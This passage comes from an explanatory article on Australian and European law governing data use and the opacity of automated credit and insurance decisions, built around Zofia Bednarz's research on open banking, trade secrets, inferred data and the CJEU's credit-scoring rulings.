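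The rules do less to limit how much data an insurer requests. Under the data minimisation principle, a firm may collect only what it "reasonably" needs to provide the product. Insurers already sell car insurance without bank records, so it is hard to argue that they need them. But an insurer could describe its product as personally priced insurance and argue that it needs any data that help predict claims. Bednarz and colleagues found the rules unclear on this point, and considered the test much weaker than a necessity test.

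They suggested splitting the principle in two. Firms could readily use CDR data for services that could not exist without it, such as comparing a customer's current deal with others. If the data only helped personalise a product, regulators would first consider whether the use was fair to customers as a whole, especially vulnerable ones. This would address the pricing problem more directly than stricter consent rules, which cannot protect people who have no data to share.

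### The submission to the Law Reform Commission

On 30 November 2022, Bednarz and Weatherall argued to the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), which was reviewing the country's complex legislation on corporations and financial services, that it could not simplify financial law properly without considering the other rules that firms must follow. They described the conflict between the target market rules and the Privacy Act. They also described how the CDR could weaken the disclosure reform, an effect they doubted anyone had intended.

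The commission's final report reached Parliament on 18 January 2024. Its 58 recommendations aimed to make the legislation more adaptive, efficient and navigable, according to the ALRC's *Confronting Complexity* (2024). The main ones, which the law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarised in *A tangled mess*, would gather the rules on financial services into one part of the Corporations Act, put more detail in thematic rulebooks and simplify key definitions. These recommendations concerned how to organise financial law. They addressed neither of the conflicts that Bednarz and Weatherall had identified, and would leave financial law's relationship with privacy law and the CDR largely unchanged.

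### The CDR and insurance in 2026

The government had not extended the CDR to insurance by late 2026. The scheme reached energy companies in 2022 and non-bank lenders on 13 July 2026, starting with information about their products. The largest of these lenders were due to begin sharing customers' data on 9 November. *Loan behold*, a guide to the expansion by the law firm Mallesons, reported that there was still no timeline for insurance.

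This means that insurers do not have to share the data they hold, but it does not prevent them from receiving data from banks. In 2022, Bednarz and colleagues found no significant legal barrier to an insurer becoming an accredited recipient and asking applicants for their transactions, so much of what they described could happen before the scheme formally covers insurance. But few applicants may be ready to take part. Mallesons put the number of Australians using the CDR at just over 1.3 million, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

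## How the law helps financial firms keep automated decisions secret

Target market rules and open banking both give financial firms more data about their customers. Bednarz next asked why customers learn so little about how firms use it. She published her answer in a book she edited with Monika Zalnieriute, a Lithuanian legal scholar then at UNSW. Zalnieriute studies injustices built into the AI systems that courts, governments and police use, according to Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Monika Zalnieriute*, and now works in Brussels on AI in courts.

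Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023) edited *Money, Power, and AI*. Its contributors come from several parts of the world and include lawyers, social scientists, a computer scientist and public officials, among them an ombudsman. The first part of the book is about banks and other financial firms, the second is about governments, and the third is about safeguards that might work for both. The editors thanked ADM+S and the Australian Research Council for funding, and the Santander Financial Institute for a research prize it had given Bednarz.

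The editors treated banks and states together because banks and states use some of the same tools. In *AI at the Intersection of Money and Power*, Zalnieriute and Bednarz wrote that governments are adopting systems that private companies have spent decades developing. For example, China's Social Credit System has roots in automated credit scoring, and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly accused welfare recipients of owing money, used a kind of data analysis that banks had long used to detect fraud. Governments also fund technology that companies later sell and protect as trade secrets. The editors wanted specialists in public and private law to discuss these problems together because they thought the financial industry's power over people was comparable to a government's.

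The comparison has limits, because a customer refused by one bank can apply to another, while a welfare recipient has only one government to apply to. But applying to another bank helps less if both banks buy the same credit score.

Bednarz wrote her own chapter with Linda Przhedetsky, then a doctoral candidate in Sydney researching software that landlords' agents use to select tenants. They accepted that some models are hard to explain, but argued that "opacity is a choice made by organisations, often on purpose". Transparent systems cost more to build, and the law often lets firms withhold explanations they could give. The chapter uses examples from several countries to show how this happens, but does not measure how secretive lenders are.

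### What a credit score discloses

FICO, an American credit scoring company, publishes the weights of the five categories in its scores. Payment history counts for 35%, amounts owed for 30%, length of credit history for 15%, new credit for 10% and the mix of credit types for 10%.

Suppose a borrower pays a credit card bill 40 days late and her score falls. She can learn from the weights that payment history matters most, but not how many points she lost by paying late, whether she would have lost fewer by paying 25 days late, or when the effect will fade. She also learns nothing about other companies' scores, which may use different weights.

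A lender then combines the score with other data in its own model. Bednarz and Przhedetsky cited reports of lenders using college grades and the time of day someone applied. Some Australians have claimed that lenders refused them because of their takeaway orders and digital media subscriptions. They may be wrong about the reasons, but they had no easy way to check.

Lenders have only limited duties to explain a refusal. In Australia, a lender that refuses credit based on information from a credit reporting agency must tell the applicant so in writing, and say how to see and correct the information. British lenders must name the agency they used, if any. Lenders in neither country have to tell the applicant what led to the refusal. This matters because mistakes are common. In a study of 1,001 American consumers, 26% found inaccuracies in their credit reports.

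A lender may also fail to discover its own mistakes. If it turns away someone who would have repaid, it never sees them repay, and a model trained on its past decisions may learn to reject similar people.

Bednarz and Przhedetsky acknowledged that credit scores predict default surprisingly well. Lenders also defend using unusual data as a way to help people who cannot get a loan without a credit history, or a credit history without a loan. Bednarz and Przhedetsky called this argument a convenient excuse for using more data. It may be an excuse and still be true for some applicants.

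### Trade secrets

A company that patents an invention has to publish how it works. Bednarz and Przhedetsky argued that patent and copyright law protect algorithms poorly, so companies rely on trade secrets law, which protects commercial information only while it stays confidential. A bank that buys a model from a supplier may be unable to see the code or the training data, and then has to rely on the supplier's assurance that the model is fair.

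Companies have claimed similar protection for what their models infer about people. In a 2020 submission to an Australian government review, Facebook said it had invested in its inferences and that people should not have all the rights over them that they have over other personal information, particularly the rights to correction and erasure. Bednarz and Przhedetsky also pointed to trade agreements that limit governments' power to demand access to source code, which could make independent audits harder.

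Trade secrets law mainly stops competitors from taking confidential information. It does not in itself excuse a firm from telling customers or regulators what another law requires it to disclose. It is therefore most effective at keeping models secret where the duty to explain is already weak or includes an exception.

### De-identified and inferred data

Privacy law generally covers only information about identifiable people. Bednarz and Przhedetsky described a profile that records a person's age, clothes size, health problems, household size and income, but no name, address, email or IP address. A firm could argue that the profile represents a theoretical customer and so falls outside the law.

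An insurer can train a model on thousands of de-identified records and find that people with certain shopping habits make more claims. Privacy law applies again when the insurer prices a policy for a named applicant, because the insurer is then using personal data. But by then it has already learned the pattern, and the people in the records had little say in that.

Models can also derive facts or predictions about people from other data. One study found that people who liked Hello Kitty on Facebook tended to be Democrats, African-American, Christian and slightly younger than average. Few of them would have expected to reveal this. Bednarz and Przhedetsky first treated it as an open question whether privacy law covers such inferred data, then concluded that the rules "do not apply".

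That conclusion goes too far, at least for Australia. The Privacy Act's definition of personal information includes an opinion about an identifiable person, whether or not it is true. This seems to cover a prediction in a named customer's file. It is less clear whether the Act covers a pattern that nobody has written down and that exists only inside a model.

In an April 2025 article, Bednarz and two colleagues examined Vitality, an insurance wellness scheme that uses customers' health and exercise data, mainly in aggregated form, to project how their behaviour and health will change. They argued that weakly regulated use of such de-identified data could cause collective harm even if the insurance itself is beneficial, though they studied only one scheme.

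The article adds to the opacity chapter because a right to an explanation helps only people who have a decision to ask about. Customers who share their exercise data may help an insurer predict the health of similar people who never joined. Those people have given no consent that they could withdraw, and they could not find out what the insurer had learned from others by looking at their own files.

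### Proposed remedies

Bednarz and Przhedetsky grouped the possible remedies by whether they restrict what firms do, inform consumers or help regulators. They thought remedies that prevent secrecy were the most urgent.

A government can restrict the data that firms use. Denmark lets financial firms use social media data for marketing but not to judge whether someone can repay a loan. But regulators would have to keep adding to a list of banned data as firms found new sources. Bednarz and Przhedetsky suggested listing the permitted data instead. American health insurers, for instance, may base their underwriting on only four factors: age, location, smoking, and whether the policy covers an individual or a family. A short list is easier to enforce, but it could exclude data that would help someone without a credit history get a loan.

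Governments can also limit how long data count against someone. Australian lenders can keep information about a financial hardship arrangement for only 12 months. Bednarz and Przhedetsky warned that such limits may not apply to data that firms buy elsewhere, or to private scores that indirectly reflect the same history.

Governments could require firms to tell consumers when software has assessed them and what would have changed the result. They could also make scores simpler. In Sri Lanka, a single bureau gives each borrower one score between 250 and 900, so nobody has to reconcile scores from competing agencies. Australians can get a free credit report every three months. But lenders with enough data can build their own scores, and consumers still have to find and correct mistakes.

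Regulators are better placed to examine a model. They could inspect its code or test it with invented applicants. For example, a regulator might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the results. The lender would not have to publish anything, so it could keep its trade secrets. But the invented applicants would need realistic shopping and browsing histories, or the test would miss a model that infers sex from those histories. Bednarz and Przhedetsky also considered certification, but worried that firms would pass once and then stop checking.

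Bednarz and Przhedetsky most directly questioned the remedy of making firms prove a causal link between the data they use and the risk. Jerry found that Android users drive more safely than iPhone users. Under such a rule, a car insurer could not charge iPhone users more unless it showed that the phone itself affected how they drove. Bednarz and Przhedetsky did not suggest that insurers were using the finding.

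They objected that an insurer might collect more data to prove the link. If iPhone users have more accidents because they are distracted more often, the insurer has a reason to monitor how drivers use their phones. It might then charge careful iPhone users less, but everyone would have considerably less privacy. A strict causal test could also exclude familiar factors such as a driver's postcode, which may predict claims without causing them. New York's weaker requirement of a valid explanation avoids some of these problems.

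Zalnieriute's chapter raises a further objection to relying on transparency. Writing about governments, she criticised what she called "procedural fetishism", the belief that procedural safeguards are enough to control powerful institutions. The same criticism applies to banks. If a lender charged people more because they had no data to share, explaining this clearly would not reduce what they pay.

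### The comparison with human decisions

Defenders of automation can reply that human decisions are opaque too. A loan officer may not know why they distrusted an applicant, and may make up a reason afterwards. Bednarz and Przhedetsky accepted that people's decisions can be unexplainable, but argued that secrecy increases with automation. They cited Frank Pasquale's book *The Black Box Society* for this claim and did not compare human and automated decisions directly.

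Their own proposals suggest that a model can be easier to examine than a person, provided the law gives someone access to it. A regulator could run thousands of invented applicants through a model, but could not easily do the same with a loan officer. This supports their argument that law contributes to opacity, but not their claim that automation always makes secrecy worse.

Adding a human reviewer may not help much. In another chapter, as summarised by Zalnieriute and Bednarz, Tatiana Cutts argues that a person who cannot see the reasons for a prediction cannot judge how much weight to give it.

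### European law since 2023

Three weeks after the book came out, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its methods, but it refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

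The German court that referred the case saw that this could leave her without an explanation. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU closed this gap by holding that a score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make or end a contract, as the National Law Review reported. The GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. It also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of these decisions.

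A second case concerned what that information must include. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her automatically, even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that a firm must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

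A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot set a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets. By this standard, FICO's five percentages would not be an adequate explanation, because they do not show how the company used a particular person's data.

The two rulings support Bednarz and Przhedetsky's view that firms use trade secrecy to avoid explaining decisions, and make this harder to do in Europe. They help customers less if a lender gives an employee a real say in the result, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only to fully automated ones. Enforcement is also slow. The Austrian customer had to return to court to enforce a final judgment in her favour.

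European legislators have also adopted two measures that Bednarz and Przhedetsky discussed when they were still proposals. One of them, the 2023 consumer credit directive, requires lenders to assess borrowers using relevant information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and excludes social networks as a source. This is closer to a list of permitted data than to a ban on particular types.

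The AI Act treats evaluating creditworthiness and pricing insurance as high-risk uses of AI, according to the Polish insurer PZU's *Regulations pertaining to the insurance market and the financial markets in Poland*. It sets requirements for these uses on risk management, data quality, human oversight and documentation. In insurance, only life and health policies count as high-risk, so a car insurer that priced by type of phone would fall outside the category.

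### Australia's notice duty

Australia's rule applies to more decisions but requires less disclosure. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies if they use computer programs to make, or help make, decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that the duty may apply to ordinary software, and even where a person makes the final decision. A bank therefore cannot avoid the duty by having an employee approve each result.

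The privacy policy must list the kinds of personal information the program uses and the kinds of decisions involved. A bank might comply by stating that it uses transaction records to assess loan applications. An applicant who read the policy would learn that software had played a part, but not why the bank refused her. Since the list covers personal information, it may omit the de-identified data that a firm used to build its model.

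The duty does carry penalties. Neely (2026), in *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure*, reported that an organisation can face a penalty of up to $66,000 for an incomplete policy, even if nobody has complained or suffered harm. He also reported that the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), had reviewed about 60 organisations' policies that year and found that a significant proportion did not comply. The OAIC published guidance on the new duty in September, in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). On 3 December, OAIC (2026) announced the first infringement and compliance notices under its new powers.

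Existing Australian law can also restrict the data that firms collect. In 2026, the Privacy Commissioner found that 2Apply, a rental application platform, had breached privacy law by collecting excessive personal data through unfair design. In *Landmark privacy determination puts rent tech platforms on notice*, Przhedetsky (2026) welcomed the ruling but argued that renters still needed stronger laws. Like rental platforms, lenders and insurers collect data from applicants who may feel unable to refuse.

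Ford reports in *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms* that a draft bill, which the government released for consultation in 2026, would require organisations to assess whether their handling of data is fair and reasonable in practice. This test could restrict what a firm does with data even if its customers have agreed to a broad privacy policy. Its effect on the problem Bednarz and colleagues identified in Vitality would depend on whether it covers data that no longer identify anyone.
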